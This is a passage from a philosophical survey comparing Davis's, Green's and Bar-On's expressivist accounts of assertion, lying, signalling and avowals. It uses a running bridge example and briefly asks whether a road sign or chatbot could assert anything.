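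Davis uses this single prohibition where Strawson and Schiffer added further intentions. It is more permissive than their conditions, as a case from Grice shows. A man playing cards with his boss gives her a fake smile. He expects her to see that it is fake, but to think that he wants her to take it as genuine. Grice held that the man does not mean that he has a good hand. Davis thinks that he does, because if the two were partners, the other players could rightly accuse them of communicating. Davis puts Strawson's example in the same class. So if the man with the fake barrier intends it to indicate his own belief, he too may mean that the bridge is closed, although he is tricking the woman in the trees. Davis concedes that intuitions about such cases are unclear and regards them as borderline.

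"Occurrent" means that the state is present to the speaker's mind at the time. Adults have believed since childhood that 2 + 2 = 4, but they think it only now and then. To express this belief, a speaker must offer an indication that he both believes it and is thinking it.

### Thoughts, beliefs and assertions

In Davis's sense, a person thinks a thought when it occurs to them, whether or not they believe it. Anyone who expresses a belief also expresses the corresponding thought, but people often express thoughts without expressing beliefs. For example, a novelist who writes "New York was nuked" expresses the thought that nuclear bombs fell on New York, but not the belief that they did.

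Davis distinguishes two kinds of speaker meaning. In *cogitative* speaker meaning, a person means something by a word, sentence or other expression, and directly expresses an idea or thought. In *cognitive* speaker meaning, a person means *that* something is so, and directly expresses a belief. The two can differ in a single remark. Someone who says ironically that Rockefeller is "in hock" means "in debt" by those words, but he means that Rockefeller is in excellent financial shape.

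A speaker expresses a belief *directly* if she does not do it by expressing another belief. In Davis's example, a student answers an invitation to the cinema with "I have to study". She directly expresses the belief that she has to study, which is what she means. By expressing that belief, she also expresses the belief that she doesn't want to go, which she only implies.

Davis holds that to assert that the bridge is closed, a speaker must both *say* and *mean* that it is. He presents this as a requirement and does not claim to have given a full definition. The requirement explains why nobody can assert something by a slip of the tongue. A hill walker who wants to say "The ridge is closed" but says "The bridge is closed" has asserted neither, because the walker meant the first and said the second.

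The following table applies these distinctions to remarks about the bridge.

| Remark | Thought that the bridge is closed | Belief that it is closed | Asserts that it is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver says, "The bridge is closed" | Expressed | Expressed directly | Yes |
| A resident says the same, as a lie | Expressed | Expressed directly | Yes |
| A villager hints at it with "I'd take the ferry" | Expressed | Expressed indirectly | No |
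| A novelist writes, "The bridge is closed" | Expressed | Not expressed | No |
| A traveller says, "If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full" | Expressed | Not expressed | No |
| The hill walker makes her slip | Not expressed | Not expressed | No |

Davis treats guesses much like fiction. Pressed to guess how many beans are in a jar, Mike says "5,639". By this he plausibly means "There are 5,639 beans in the jar," but he doesn't mean that there are, since he isn't offering his answer as an indication that he believes it. If someone calls him a fool for making a precise claim without counting, he can fairly reply that he never claimed it. An actor's lines are like the novelist's sentence, and a technician who is only testing a microphone means nothing. So Davis's account can distinguish assertion from guessing, hinting and recitation without mentioning a hearer.

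The distinction between thought and belief also separates assertions about feelings from outbursts. A person who says "I am in pain" expresses pain by expressing the belief that he is in pain, so he can assert that he is. A person who says "Ouch!" usually expresses the pain without expressing any belief about it. If he says it when he feels no pain, he is insincere but has not lied.

### How a liar expresses a belief he lacks

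Liars looked like a problem for expressivism because they don't have the belief they are supposed to be expressing. Davis answers that someone can express the belief that the bridge is closed without having that belief. "He expressed his belief" implies that he had it, but "he expressed the belief" doesn't.

The definition allows for lies because an indication can be misleading. All the leading economic indicators may point to a boom just before the economy collapses. Similarly, the lying resident can offer "The bridge is closed" as an indication that he believes it when he believes the opposite. He chooses those words because they are normally evidence of belief, and he hopes the drivers will draw the usual conclusion. If Davis had required the speaker to make his belief evident, or to act because of it, the definition would have excluded lies.

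By contrast, a look on someone's face expresses fear only if the person is afraid. An actor who isn't afraid only imitates it. Davis calls this *evidential* expression. He distinguishes it from *speaker* expression, which depends on what a person intends, and *word* expression, which depends on the conventions of a language. It is easy to confuse evidential and speaker expression when we ask whether a liar "really" expresses a belief.

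Davis also uses lies to argue against William Alston, who held that a speaker expresses a belief by recognising a rule that requires him to have it, and so taking responsibility for having it. Suppose a captured soldier tells his interrogators that an attack will begin at ten o'clock, to hide the real time. He has expressed the belief that it will begin then, but he need not accept responsibility for believing it, and he might think that anyone who complained of his dishonesty was a fool. Davis thinks Alston has the explanation backwards, because which belief a speaker ought to have depends on which belief he has expressed.

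Unlike Bach and Harnish, Davis leaves the hearer out of his account. He also differs from Williams in explaining honest assertions and lies in the same way, so he has to attribute an intention about belief to the honest speaker as well as to the liar.

### Whether the speaker needs the concept of belief

On this account, the driver *intends* his words to indicate that he *believes* the bridge is closed. This involves only two attitudes, both the driver's, compared with four in Grice's 1957 analysis. The prohibition on covert simulation does not require a further attitude, since a speaker can satisfy it simply by having no such trick in mind. But the driver's intention is still about a belief, so it seems to require the concept of belief.

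Davis's remarks about animals suggest that he accepts this. He cites the philosopher Arda Denkel's description of vervet monkeys, which give one alarm bark for eagles and another for leopards. The group drops into the undergrowth when it hears the first and climbs higher when it hears the second. Davis thinks the eagle bark plainly indicates that an eagle is coming and that the monkey is aware of it. He also thinks the monkey's reaction suggests it believes it sees an eagle. Yet he hesitates to say that the monkey expresses this belief, because that would take "quite a bit of self-reflection and cognitive sophistication". We would need evidence that the monkey was trying to produce an indication that it believed something.

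Davis is similarly cautious about infants. When a ten-month-old girl makes a noise that sounds like "cat", it is doubtful whether she means anything. A little later, it may be clear that the noise indicates that she is thinking of a cat, but unclear whether she intends it to indicate this. He says it would be an overstatement, until that is clear, to claim that she means "cat" or is expressing the idea of a cat.

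These passages allow two readings. On the demanding reading, a child must be able to think of herself as believing something before she can express a belief, and so before she can assert anything. Davis's criticism of Searle supports this reading. Searle explained meaning by an intention about an utterance's "conditions of success", and Davis objects that few speakers are likely to have that intention because few have the concept. By the same reasoning, an intention about belief should require the concept of belief.

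On a less demanding reading, the child needs only some way of picking out the state she is in, and may not fully grasp what belief is. Davis mentions in passing "ideal" speakers who have fully mastered the concepts in their intentions, which implies that ordinary speakers may not have. He also says that acting with an intention does not require reflection. A child who blurts out "She's fat!" in a supermarket can express a belief without stopping to think.

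An odd example helps to decide between the readings. Someone asks a man whether Frank's favourite belief is occurring to him, and the man says yes, although he has no idea what Frank's favourite belief is. He has offered his answer as an indication that the belief is occurring to him, but he has not expressed the belief itself, which might be that God exists. Davis concludes that the speaker's intention must represent the state through a concept that he can apply by introspection. So to express a state, the child must have a concept of it as well as being in it and producing a sign of it, though perhaps she only needs a concept that she can apply to herself by noticing what is going on in her own mind.

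If that is right, Davis requires a speaker to have some self-awareness but not the ability to work out what other people think. A three-year-old who can't yet understand that her father has a false belief about the bridge might still intend her words to indicate how things seem to her. This would be an advantage over Grice's account, but it depends on whether a child can apply a concept of belief to herself without being able to apply it to other people. If not, Davis's account excludes most of the young speakers that Grice's does.

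### Whether an indication must be for someone

A defender of Grice can argue that Davis's account still implicitly requires an audience. On this view, evidence is evidence for somebody, so intending an indication means intending that someone be able to read it. Davis finds a version of this claim in Edmund Husserl, who held that an indication is necessarily an indication *to* someone.

Davis replies that even if Husserl were right, the speaker would not need to have anyone in particular in mind. Getting married requires another person, but many people intend to marry before they have met that person. Davis also argues that Husserl was wrong, because something can indicate a fact that nobody has recognised. A patient's symptoms may indicate Lyme disease even if every doctor misreads them, and certain mountain ranges indicated continental drift long before any geologist realised it.

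The second reply is convincing about symptoms and mountains, but nobody produces those to indicate anything. The driver does produce his words for that purpose, and it is harder to see why anyone would do so if there were nobody to read the sign. Davis says that people don't need a reason for everything they intend, and that they doodle and talk to babies because they feel like it. That explains why a man might talk with no hope of being understood, but not why we should think he intends his words to indicate his beliefs. One of the cases Davis takes from Schiffer is someone scribbling calculations in private to solve a problem. He certainly intends to get the answer right, but it is much less obvious that he intends his figures to indicate what he believes, and without that intention he means nothing by them on Davis's account.

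Davis's rough definition of indication raises a related problem because it mentions a "suitably placed observer". Speaks (2008), in *Davis' neo-Gricean theory*, asks who this observer is. Someone who knew no English would learn very little about the speaker's beliefs from "The bridge is closed", so the observer presumably has to be an English speaker. But an English speaker is someone who speaks a language whose words have certain meanings, and the theory is supposed to explain what it is for words to have meanings. If the observer is instead the speaker's current audience, Grice's difficulties with absent audiences return. Green similarly says in *Expression, indication and showing what's within* that much of the theory's attraction depends on its explaining linguistic meaning without covertly presupposing linguistic conventions.

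Davis can reply in two ways. First, he doubts that anyone can define indication, and says that a speaker can intend to give an indication without intending anything about suitably placed observers. Second, he holds that we can identify a language without first knowing what its words mean, partly because its conventions perpetuate themselves, as today's usage grows out of earlier usage. If he is right, he could identify English speakers by the history of their usage and avoid the circularity.

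Speaks also imagines a man who feels so misunderstood that he says, "The bridge is closed, but I don't expect anyone to be able to figure out that I believe it." The man seems to mean both halves. But Davis thinks that people intend only what they expect to bring about, so the man apparently cannot intend his words to indicate his belief. Davis can answer that the man expects his words to indicate his belief even though he expects everyone to misread them, as doctors may misread a symptom. But this answer works only if Husserl was wrong, so the two objections either both succeed or both fail.

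Another of Speaks's objections is easier to answer. Someone who says "I believe that the bridge is closed" surely intends to give evidence that he believes it is closed. The definition therefore seems to count him as meaning that the bridge *is* closed, when he may have meant only that he believes it is. Davis's distinction between direct and indirect expression answers this objection. The speaker directly expresses the belief that he believes the bridge is closed, and in doing so indirectly expresses the belief that it is closed. He therefore means that he believes the bridge is closed, and implies that it is.

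### A road sign and a chatbot

Davis developed his definition for people, so applying it to machines goes beyond his own examples. The automatic road sign fits two of his three senses of expression or indication. The lit sign is evidence that the bridge is closed, just as a symptom is evidence of a disease. Its words also express the thought that the bridge is closed, because English sentences express thoughts by convention. But the sign has no intentions, so it does not express a belief in the sense that assertion requires.

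The engineer who installed the sign could intend it to indicate something about her beliefs or her employer's. But Davis requires the expressed state to be occurrent, and she may be asleep when the barrier comes down, so it is hard to say that she expresses the belief that the bridge is closed today. Davis would have to trace the message to something more general that she had in mind when she set up the system, such as the belief that the bridge is closed whenever the sign is lit.

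Davis holds that a liar can express a belief he does not have. If so, a chatbot does not need to believe that the bridge is closed to assert it. It does need to produce the sentence as an indication that it believes this, which requires an intention. For Davis, intending to do something involves expecting to do it partly because one wants to. A chatbot with no expectations or wants would therefore assert nothing, and even one that had them would still need some concept of its own beliefs.

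Evidence that a chatbot's sentences reliably reflect some belief-like state inside it would not settle whether it makes assertions either. On Davis's account, its sentences could be like buying car insurance, which is good evidence of what the buyer believes but is not normally an expression of that belief. To count the chatbot's reply as an assertion, we would have to know that it produced the sentence in order to give evidence of its belief-like state.

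## Green: assertion as open commitment and the showing of belief

Davis explains expression by what a speaker intends his words to indicate, whereas Mitchell Green begins with what behaviour allows other people to find out. In *Self-Expression* (2007), Green argues that expressing a state of mind makes it available to others, and that people can do this without intending to, as when they smile at a friend before thinking about it. Asserting that the bridge is closed takes more, because the speaker has to do it openly, but Green doesn't think the speaker has to be trying to change anyone's mind.

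### Showing and signalling

In Green's sense, to show something is to put others in a position to know about it. Witek (2021) illustrates Green's three kinds of showing in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*. An astronomer can use calculations to show *that* there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. A man can show his mosquito bites by uncovering them so that others can see them. He can also draw his new house to show his friends *how* it looks. The man has shown his bites even if nobody looks at them, but he can't show bites he doesn't have.

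The requirements for a signal are less strict. Green (2019), in *From Signaling and Expression to Conversation and Fiction*, distinguishes *signals*, which have the function of conveying information, from mere cues, which convey information without having that function. A mosquito finds people by the carbon dioxide they breathe out, but breathing out doesn't have the function of guiding mosquitoes. Sweating shows that a person is hot, but its only function seems to be to cool the body. A signal's function can come from natural selection as well as from someone's plans. Blushing may therefore be a signal, even though nobody can blush at will, if it evolved to let others know that a person realises she has broken a social rule.

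A signal can also misinform. The bright colours of a poisonous tree frog both signal and show that it is poisonous. A harmless frog that has evolved the same colours gives the same signal but does not show that it is poisonous.

Under Green's 2007 definition of self-expression, a person (A) expresses a state of mind (B) if she is in that state and, in the words Witek quotes, "some action or behaviour of A's both shows and signals her B". A sincere smile both shows and signals friendliness. A shiver shows that someone is cold but doesn't signal it, since the function of shivering is to generate heat. A false smile signals friendliness but can't show it.

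Dorit Bar-On objected that this definition lets people express fear just by deliberately supplying good evidence of it. Suppose a brain scanner detects activity typical of fear in a woman's brain, and she hands the results to a friend. She has shown her fear, but it would be odd to say that she has expressed it. Green now holds that expressing a state requires showing it in a way that suits states of that kind. We usually express an emotion by letting others perceive it. He thinks we can see someone's anger by seeing an angry face, much as we see a house by seeing its front. A sad face needn't reveal what the person is sad about, but it is hard to express a belief without making clear what the belief is. That usually takes words, which provide evidence of the belief.

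### Doing something openly

Green denies that speaker meaning requires an intention to affect an addressee, because of cases such as Joan of Arc and the uncle's portrait, but he agrees with Grice that speakers act openly. He explains openness using jaywalking, which a person may do by accident, on purpose, or flagrantly. A flagrant jaywalker intends to cross and also intends to make that intention manifest, perhaps by swaggering. Green calls such an act *overt*, and defines speaker meaning as "overtly manifesting either one's psychological state or one's commitments".

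Applied to the driver who says "The bridge is closed", the definition requires that

- he shows that he is committed to the bridge's being closed, or shows that he believes it;
- he intends to do so;
- he intends to make this intention manifest.

These conditions don't concern what the other driver will think. "Manifest" means only that a suitable observer could notice the intention, and Green allows that the people present may be too distracted, drunk or slow to notice it. The suspect who says "I was at home" for the tenth time therefore meets the conditions, even if he has stopped caring what the police think. The woman who writes "The bridge is closed" in her notebook and burns the page is still a difficult case. If she makes sure that nobody could ever read it, she doesn't seem to have made anything available to anyone. Green's account therefore probably requires a possible audience,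 though not an intended one.

A speaker can act openly without revealing who she is. In one of Green's examples, Pedro finds a note on his windscreen that reads "You're bald, Mister!" The writer hides whose belief it is but makes it plain that she means to reveal one.

Green also uses openness to object to Bernard Williams, who holds that a speaker makes an insincere assertion simply by saying something and intending the addressee to think the speaker believes it. Green imagines rehearsing a gangster's lines from *Guys and Dolls* while someone eavesdrops from the closet. He knows that the eavesdropper is there and that this person doesn't realise he is rehearsing. Out of spite, he intends the eavesdropper to think that he believes what the gangster says. He satisfies Williams's definition but has only pretended to assert anything, because his plan works only if he hides what he is doing.

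According to Witek, Green distinguishes three things that a person can mean by acting openly: an object, a fact and a commitment. A driver who pulls back a branch so that others can see the barrier may mean the barrier itself, or the fact that the bridge is closed. On this view, Herod in Grice's example would mean that John the Baptist was dead, although Grice denied that he did. Neither the driver nor Herod asserts anything. People can mean that something is so in this way only if it is so, but they can assert what is false. In asserting that the bridge is closed, a person openly shows a commitment, which he really has even if the bridge is open.

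### What an asserter is committed to

Green divides commitment into three parts. *Liability* means that the speaker is right or wrong depending on the facts. *Frankness* is sincerity, which for assertion means believing what one says. *Fidelity* covers how the speaker should behave afterwards, for example by giving reasons if asked. The table shows how he uses these to separate assertion from similar acts.

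| Act | Right or wrong depending on the facts? | What sincerity requires | What the speaker should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Believing it | Give strong reasons if challenged |
| Conjecture | Yes | Having some reason to think it true, and perhaps intending to investigate | Give some reasons if challenged, and be ready to find out |
| Presumption | Yes | Intending to treat it as true | Treat it as true |
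| Educated guess | Yes | Having some reason to think it true | Give some reasons if challenged |
| Sheer guess | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supposition | No | Intending to explore what follows from it | Reason from it |

Green doesn't claim that these requirements are exact. He thinks cultural evolution has shaped assertion as a practice for passing on reliable information, and such a practice may never have developed a fixed rule about whether speakers need knowledge, justification or just truth.

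He then defines assertion in two ways, as overtly expressing a belief and as overtly undertaking the kind of commitment in the first row of the table, and declines to choose between them. Both definitions make assertion intentional. Suppose a traveller asserts that the bridge is closed, and also that the ferry is full if the bridge is closed. He is now committed to the ferry being full, perhaps without noticing, but he hasn't asserted it. Green compares such cases to someone who clicks "pay now" by accident and may have to pay, but hasn't promised to.

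The definition in terms of belief has to separate assertion from hinting, since people who hint at something also express a belief in it. John MacFarlane thinks it can't. Green replies that many hints aren't overt. In his example, someone asks Georgina where the cyclotron is, and she answers, "Somewhere in the south of town." She expresses her belief that she can't be more precise, but not openly. A referee who damns a candidate with faint praise, however, deliberately makes her low opinion obvious. Green accepts that she has *told* the committee that the candidate is mediocre, and so has asserted it. By the same reasoning, the villager who says "I'd take the ferry" asserts that something is wrong with the bridge if he says it in a knowing enough way. On Davis's account he only implies it, which fits better with our reluctance to call the remark a lie when the bridge is fine.

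Green thinks assertion probably requires words, but not whole sentences. He imagines a community whose language, Phrasish, consists entirely of phrases. If a horse has escaped and someone who saw it run into the woods says "Behind the barn", he has lied, so he must have asserted something. This matters for young children, whose remarks are often that short.

### How asserting can show a belief

Nobody can see another person's belief that the bridge is closed, so an assertion can show it only by being very good evidence of it. But a liar can say the same words as easily as an honest person. Biologists face a similar problem with animal signals. If harmless frogs can frighten off predators by looking poisonous, without using energy to make poison, their descendants may become so common that predators learn to ignore the colours. Some signals stay reliable because they are hard to fake. One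 kind, called a *handicap*, is hard to fake because producing it takes a lot of energy or puts the animal at risk. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which takes energy to grow and makes the bird slower and easier for predators to spot. A weak peacock that grew a long tail would probably not live long, so one that survives with a long tail is probably fit.

In his 2009 paper on speech acts and the handicap principle, Green argues that assertions work like handicaps. Witek's summary of the paper suggests the following steps:

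1. There is a norm that people who assert something should believe it, and those who break the norm risk losing credibility.
2. People work hard to keep their credibility, so losing it is a real cost.
3. A speaker who doesn't believe what he asserts exposes himself to that cost, while one who does believe it is much safer.
4. Speakers therefore have a good reason not to assert what they don't believe.
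5. An assertion is therefore strong evidence that the speaker believes what he says. If he does believe it, he has shown his belief.

Suppose the resident who wants less traffic gains 4 points if he gets drivers to turn round. If he lies about the bridge, there is a one in four chance that his neighbours will find out and stop trusting him, and he then loses 20 points. On average a lie gains him 4 points and loses him 5, so he does better to keep quiet. When he believes that the bridge is closed, he can say so and gain the 4 points without that risk. A neighbour who knows all this can conclude from his words that he believes them. But suppose a stranger who is only passing through tells the same lie and would lose only 4 points if anyone found out. On average the lie gains him 4 points and loses him 1, so his words are poor evidence of what he believes.

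Green notes that a rash assertion can end someone's career, which gives people a reason to check their facts before speaking. This would make assertions evidence about what they describe as well as about the speaker's mind.

In *Assertions, Handicaps, and Social Norms*, Graham (2020) agrees that norms help to keep assertion reliable but argues that they are deterrents rather than handicaps. A handicap burdens honest signalers too, since even a healthy peacock has to carry its tail. Norms penalize a speaker only if he lies and someone catches him.

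This affects how good the evidence is, because someone has to catch the liar. *Assertions* (2025), a reply to Graham, uses game theory to argue that assertions are often weak evidence of belief even with deterrents. In its main example, a baker who wants his friend to invest tells her that the market is good. She can trust him or make the effort to check. If he were always honest, she would have no reason to check, but if she never checked, he could profit by lying. In the only stable outcome, he sometimes lies and she sometimes checks. With one admittedly extreme set of payoffs, his assertion raises the probability that he believes the market is good from 66 per cent to only 66.44 per cent. The calculation about the resident left out this difficulty because it treated the chance of detection as fixed. Guilt would help, because a speaker who feels guilty about lying suffers whether or not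 anyone checks, and in this respect guilt is more like a handicap.

Another objection concerns the last step. *Self-expression, expressiveness, and sincerity* (2010) argues that what a speaker stands to lose gives us a reason to think he has a belief, but doesn't show the belief. Green can answer that evidence shows a fact when it is strong enough to give people knowledge of it, as the astronomer's calculations are. That reply is fair when the speaker has a reputation to protect and is talking to people who can check what he says, but it is much less convincing for the stranger, who has still made an assertion. So Green's argument may explain why assertion is a useful practice, but it can't explain what makes each assertion an assertion.

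Witek doubts that the norm explains why assertions are paired with beliefs and requests with desires. He thinks it presupposes these pairings and helps keep them stable. He also finds a circularity in Green's claim that such norms help speakers indicate the force of what they say. If a speaker shows his belief by asserting, he can't also rely on showing that belief to make clear that he is asserting.

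### Lies and commitment

The resident who lies about the bridge has no belief that it is closed, so he can't show one. Green wrote in 2009 that someone who makes an insincere assertion "only appears to show her belief". If expressing a belief requires showing it, as in the 2007 definition, then liars don't express beliefs. And if assertion is the overt expression of belief, it seems to follow that liars don't assert anything, which is plainly wrong.

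In "Assertion and Convention", Green avoids this by distinguishing between expressing *one's* belief and performing an act that is *expressive of* belief. An honest driver who says that the bridge is closed expresses his belief. The lying resident's act is only expressive of belief, but Green counts both as expressing belief in a broader sense, which is enough for assertion. Davis draws a similar distinction, but he can appeal to the liar's intention to indicate a belief. Green needs another explanation of what makes an act expressive of a belief the speaker doesn't have.

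Green's theory of signals suggests how a lie could express a belief the liar lacks. A harmless frog's colours signal poison because colours of that type evolved to convey that a frog is poisonous. Similarly, a lie may express belief because assertion has the function of conveying belief. But Green also argues that assertions are good evidence of belief because speakers have something to lose by asserting what they don't believe. Assertion therefore conveys belief because of the commitment it involves, and a liar makes that commitment too. A resident who lies that a bridge is closed commits himself just as an honest driver who said so would, and drivers who find it open can blame him because he really did make that commitment.

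Witek reaches a similar conclusion about facial expressions. Someone who openly puts on a scowl without being angry can't be showing anger, yet Green says the scowler means it. Witek suggests that the scowler shows a commitment to being angry, though not yet the specific kind that goes with asserting or presuming. Witek is inclined to treat sincere scowls the same way, since he sees no independent reason to think that only insincere scowls create expectations, but he says the question needs empirical study.

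In Green's account, commitment takes over most of the role that belief was meant to play. Belief still helps to determine which commitment the speaker undertakes. Without the requirement of sincere belief, asserting that the bridge is closed would differ less from conjecturing that it is. But a speaker can undertake a commitment to be sincere without being sincere, and so can assert something without believing it. Green's definitions clearly exclude a speaker with no intentions, since such a speaker can't do anything overtly, but they don't clearly settle whether a speaker with no beliefs at all could assert things.

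### Organic meaning

Grice's distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning leaves out much animal communication. A prairie dog's alarm call can mean that a predator is near when there isn't one, so it lacks natural meaning. It probably lacks nonnatural meaning too, unless the prairie dog has intentions about what other prairie dogs will recognise. Green says that the call has *organic meaning*, meaning roughly that it is designed to convey information. Biologists already talk this way, as when they say that a millipede's glow means that the millipede is noxious.

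In *Organic meaning*, Green presents organic meaning as a link between Grice's natural and nonnatural meaning. Like nonnatural meaning, it includes cases of communication, but it doesn't require a creature to intend to communicate or to affect what others think. Speaker meaning is then a special case of organic meaning in which the creature signals openly and on purpose.

The table arranges Green's distinctions by how much they seem to require.

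| What happens | Example | What it requires | Concepts of mind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | A mosquito follows carbon dioxide to a person | Information that another creature can use | None |
| Signal, with organic meaning | A millipede glows | A trait or behaviour with the function of conveying information | None |
| Self-expression | Someone smiles sincerely without thinking about it | A signal that shows a state the creature is in | None, though the creature must have the state |
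| Speaker meaning | Someone openly scowls | An intention to show something, and to make that intention manifest | Intention, and some idea of what others could notice |
| Assertion | A driver says, "The bridge is closed" | An overt expression of belief, or an overt commitment, in words | The same, and either belief or some grasp of being answerable |

The large step is to speaker meaning, which is the first stage that requires a creature to have an intention about one of its own intentions. Even there, Green requires less than Grice did in 1957. The driver intends to make manifest his intention to show something, which involves two attitudes, or three if he intends to show his belief. Grice's second clause involved four, and two of those were the addressee's.

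An automatic road sign counts as a signal, because its makers designed it to convey information. When its sensor works, it also shows that the bridge is closed. It doesn't express anything, since it has no states of mind to show. A chatbot's sentences could in principle express its beliefs without any intention on its part, if it had something like beliefs and its training had shaped the sentences to convey them. Davis's account rules this out, because he holds that expressing a belief always takes an intention. But the chatbot wouldn't be asserting anything in Green's sense unless it also acted openly.

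Animal signals can be complex without amounting to assertion. Green thinks there is reason to believe that some animals can repeat and combine signals systematically, but he adds that this doesn't mean we can usefully separate the force of those signals from their content. There may be no answer to whether a prairie dog's call reports a predator or tells the others to hide, and if there isn't, the call can't be an assertion as opposed to a command.

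Włodarczyk objects in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities* that Green's approach focuses on the function of communicative behaviour and ignores the mechanisms that produce it. Two animals might give alarm calls with the same function, one by reflex and the other because it has noticed that its companions haven't seen the eagle. Both calls have organic meaning, but only the second animal comes close to meaning something as a speaker does.

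## Bar-On: expressive acts, their products and communication without concepts of mind

Davis and Green hold that a person who asserts something intends to give a sign of what she believes or is committed to. Dorit Bar-On begins with behaviour that needs no such intention, such as groaning, reaching for a toy or blurting out a remark. In *Speaking My Mind* (2004) she asks why people have special authority about their own states of mind, and she has since applied the book's account of expression to animal communication and the origins of language. If she is right about expression, a speaker can express a belief without ever thinking about beliefs, though she did not set out to define assertion.

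### Two senses of "express"

In *Expression and Meaning*, an online keynote lecture, Bar-On adopts the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between two kinds of expression. In *a-expression* ("a" for action), a person or animal expresses a state of mind by some means, as when a dog expresses affection by licking its owner. In *s-expression* ("s" for semantic), a sentence expresses a proposition. "It is raining" and "Es regnet" s-express the same proposition, whoever utters them and whatever that person believes.

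A woman meeting a friend off the ferry may hug him, say "It's great to see you" or say "I'm so glad to see you". Each act expresses her joy. The hug expresses no proposition, and the two sentences express different ones, since only the second is about her. The same sentence can express different states. A man on the verge of tears may express his sadness by saying "I'm feeling sad", but he may instead say it flatly, expressing his belief that he is sad, because his therapist has convinced him of it.

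Bar-On points out that "claim" and "statement", like "building" and "painting", can refer to an act or to its product. "The driver's claim was hasty" is about the act, and "The driver's claim follows from the engineer's report" is about the product. In her view, only the driver expresses a belief, and his sentence expresses a proposition.

Some philosophers hold instead that the sentence itself expresses a type of belief. Bar-On replies that one person may believe that the bridge is closed while others hope, fear or doubt that it is, and that there is no good reason to call the content these attitudes share a belief. Her view also fits Frege's distinction between content and force, since the clause after "if" in a conditional expresses its usual proposition even though the speaker expresses no belief in it.

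Sellars recognised a third, causal sense of "express", which covers uncontrolled movements that reveal a state of mind. Bar-On mostly sets this sense aside because she is interested in what an individual does rather than what merely happens in its body. The line between the two isn't sharp, and she accepts that some animal displays may be expressive only in the causal sense.

### A groan, a complaint and a lie

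A driver who has shut his hand in the car door may groan or say, "I'm in pain." Both acts express his pain, but only the second produces something that can be true or false. If he says, "The bridge is closed," he expresses a belief, although his sentence is about the bridge, not his belief.

| What happens | State the act expresses | Proposition the product expresses |
|---|---|---|
| The driver groans | His pain | None |
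| He exclaims, "I'm in pain" | His pain | That he is in pain |
| His passenger says, "He's in pain" | Her belief that he is in pain | That he is in pain |
| A man repeats his therapist's conclusion, "I'm feeling sad" | His belief that he is sad | That he is sad |
| The driver says, "The bridge is closed" | His belief that it is closed | That the bridge is closed |
| A resident says the same, as a lie | No belief of his that it is closed | That the bridge is closed |

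In the last two rows the product is the same but the acts differ. Bar-On thinks that expressing one's state of mind is a way of showing it. Like Green, she also thinks that nobody can show what isn't there, so the resident can't express a belief he lacks. She compares an animal that bares its teeth without being angry to a branch cut from its tree, where an onlooker sees the branch but no tree. Similarly, drivers who hear the lie hear words that usually come from a belief, but the resident doesn't have that belief. Bar-On allows that a person can show sadness without showing *her* sadness, so perhaps the resident shows belief in a similarly weak sense.

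The resident has still made an assertion. Bar-On allows for this, since she says that someone who makes a claim typically, but not invariably, expresses the matching belief. Her remarks about pain and similar states suggest how to treat the exceptions. A person can say she is in pain when she isn't, but she then violates a condition on saying so properly. By the same reasoning, the resident makes a claim, but improperly.

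Expressing a belief is therefore not necessary for assertion, although it is necessary for asserting properly. Voicing what is on one's mind is not sufficient either. In Bar-On's example, someone who remarks "It's getting late" may be voicing a thought that just occurred to him without asserting anything. So her distinction explains what an honest assertion expresses, but not what makes an utterance an assertion.

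### Avowals

An *avowal* is a spontaneous remark in which someone ascribes a present state of mind to herself, such as "I'm scared of that dog." People rarely challenge avowals. It would be odd to ask "How do you know?" when a driver cries out that he is in pain, though the question would be fair if he had said that the bridge was closed.

A simple form of expressivism treats avowals such as "I'm in pain" as groans in verbal form, which would explain why nobody asks for the evidence behind them. Bar-On rejects this view because "I'm in pain" is in other ways an ordinary statement. If a man says it truly, someone else can truly say "He's in pain", and a doctor can use it as a premise to infer that somebody is in pain, which nobody can do with a groan.

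Bar-On's solution is to compare the driver's act to a groan and the sentence it produces to the passenger's statement. The act comes directly from the driver's pain, so he has nothing to justify, but the sentence is true or false like any other. Only the driver can express his pain, though the passenger can tell people about it, perhaps very reliably.

Davis's analysis, by contrast, places a judgment about the driver's own mind between the pain and the words. Bar-On thinks speaking one's mind need not rest on such a judgment. The man with the therapist does rely on one, and we could sensibly ask him why he thinks he is sad. If every avowal rested on such a judgment, it would be puzzling that the same question seems out of place in other cases.

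Davis could reply that people judge their own pains so reliably that nobody bothers to ask for their evidence. That would explain why the question is pointless, but it explains less well why someone who asks it seems to misunderstand what the driver is doing.

### Which concepts an expresser needs

The driver needs only to be in pain to express it by groaning. To express it by saying "I'm in pain", he must also understand the word "pain", so he needs some concept of pain even if he makes no judgment about himself. To express his belief by saying "The bridge is closed", he must have that belief and the concepts of a bridge and of being closed. He doesn't need the concept of belief, because the proposition he states isn't about beliefs. On this account, the three-year-old in the back seat can express her belief about the bridge as fully as her father can.

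Two of Bar-On's remarks complicate this conclusion. She says that mastering an acquired means of expression generally requires "apprehending the link" to the states it can express. She also says that people who have mastered ethical language understand that they shouldn't make ethical claims without the corresponding attitudes. If the same is true of assertion, a competent speaker must understand that people should assert only what they believe, and that seems to require the concept of belief after all.

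Perhaps a child can apprehend the link in practice before she can think about it. A girl who calls "Teddy!" when she wants her teddy, and not at other times, has connected the word with the wanting, even if she has never thought about what wanting is. Similarly, she could say what she believes for some time before she learns that she ought to. This reading preserves the advantage over Davis and Green, but it means small children can express beliefs without having fully mastered assertion.

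### Cries, blurted remarks and prepared statements

Bar-On applies the word "express" to growls, shrugs and remarks about bridges, which critics may say stretches the word. She answers that in each case the behaviour comes directly from a state of mind and lets a suitable observer recognise that state without inferring it. Someone who takes an aspirin shows that he is in pain, but only by giving evidence of it. For the same reason, she denied that the woman with the brain scan had expressed her fear. Bar-On thinks words can become as natural as a grimace, so that we immediately recognise a person's irritation from a snide remark, even in print.

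This is plausible for remarks that people blurt out. It also easily explains solitary speech, because the definition includes an agent, a state and a means, but no addressee. On this account, the man who mutters "The bridge is closed" alone in his car expresses his belief, which Bach and Harnish would have to deny.

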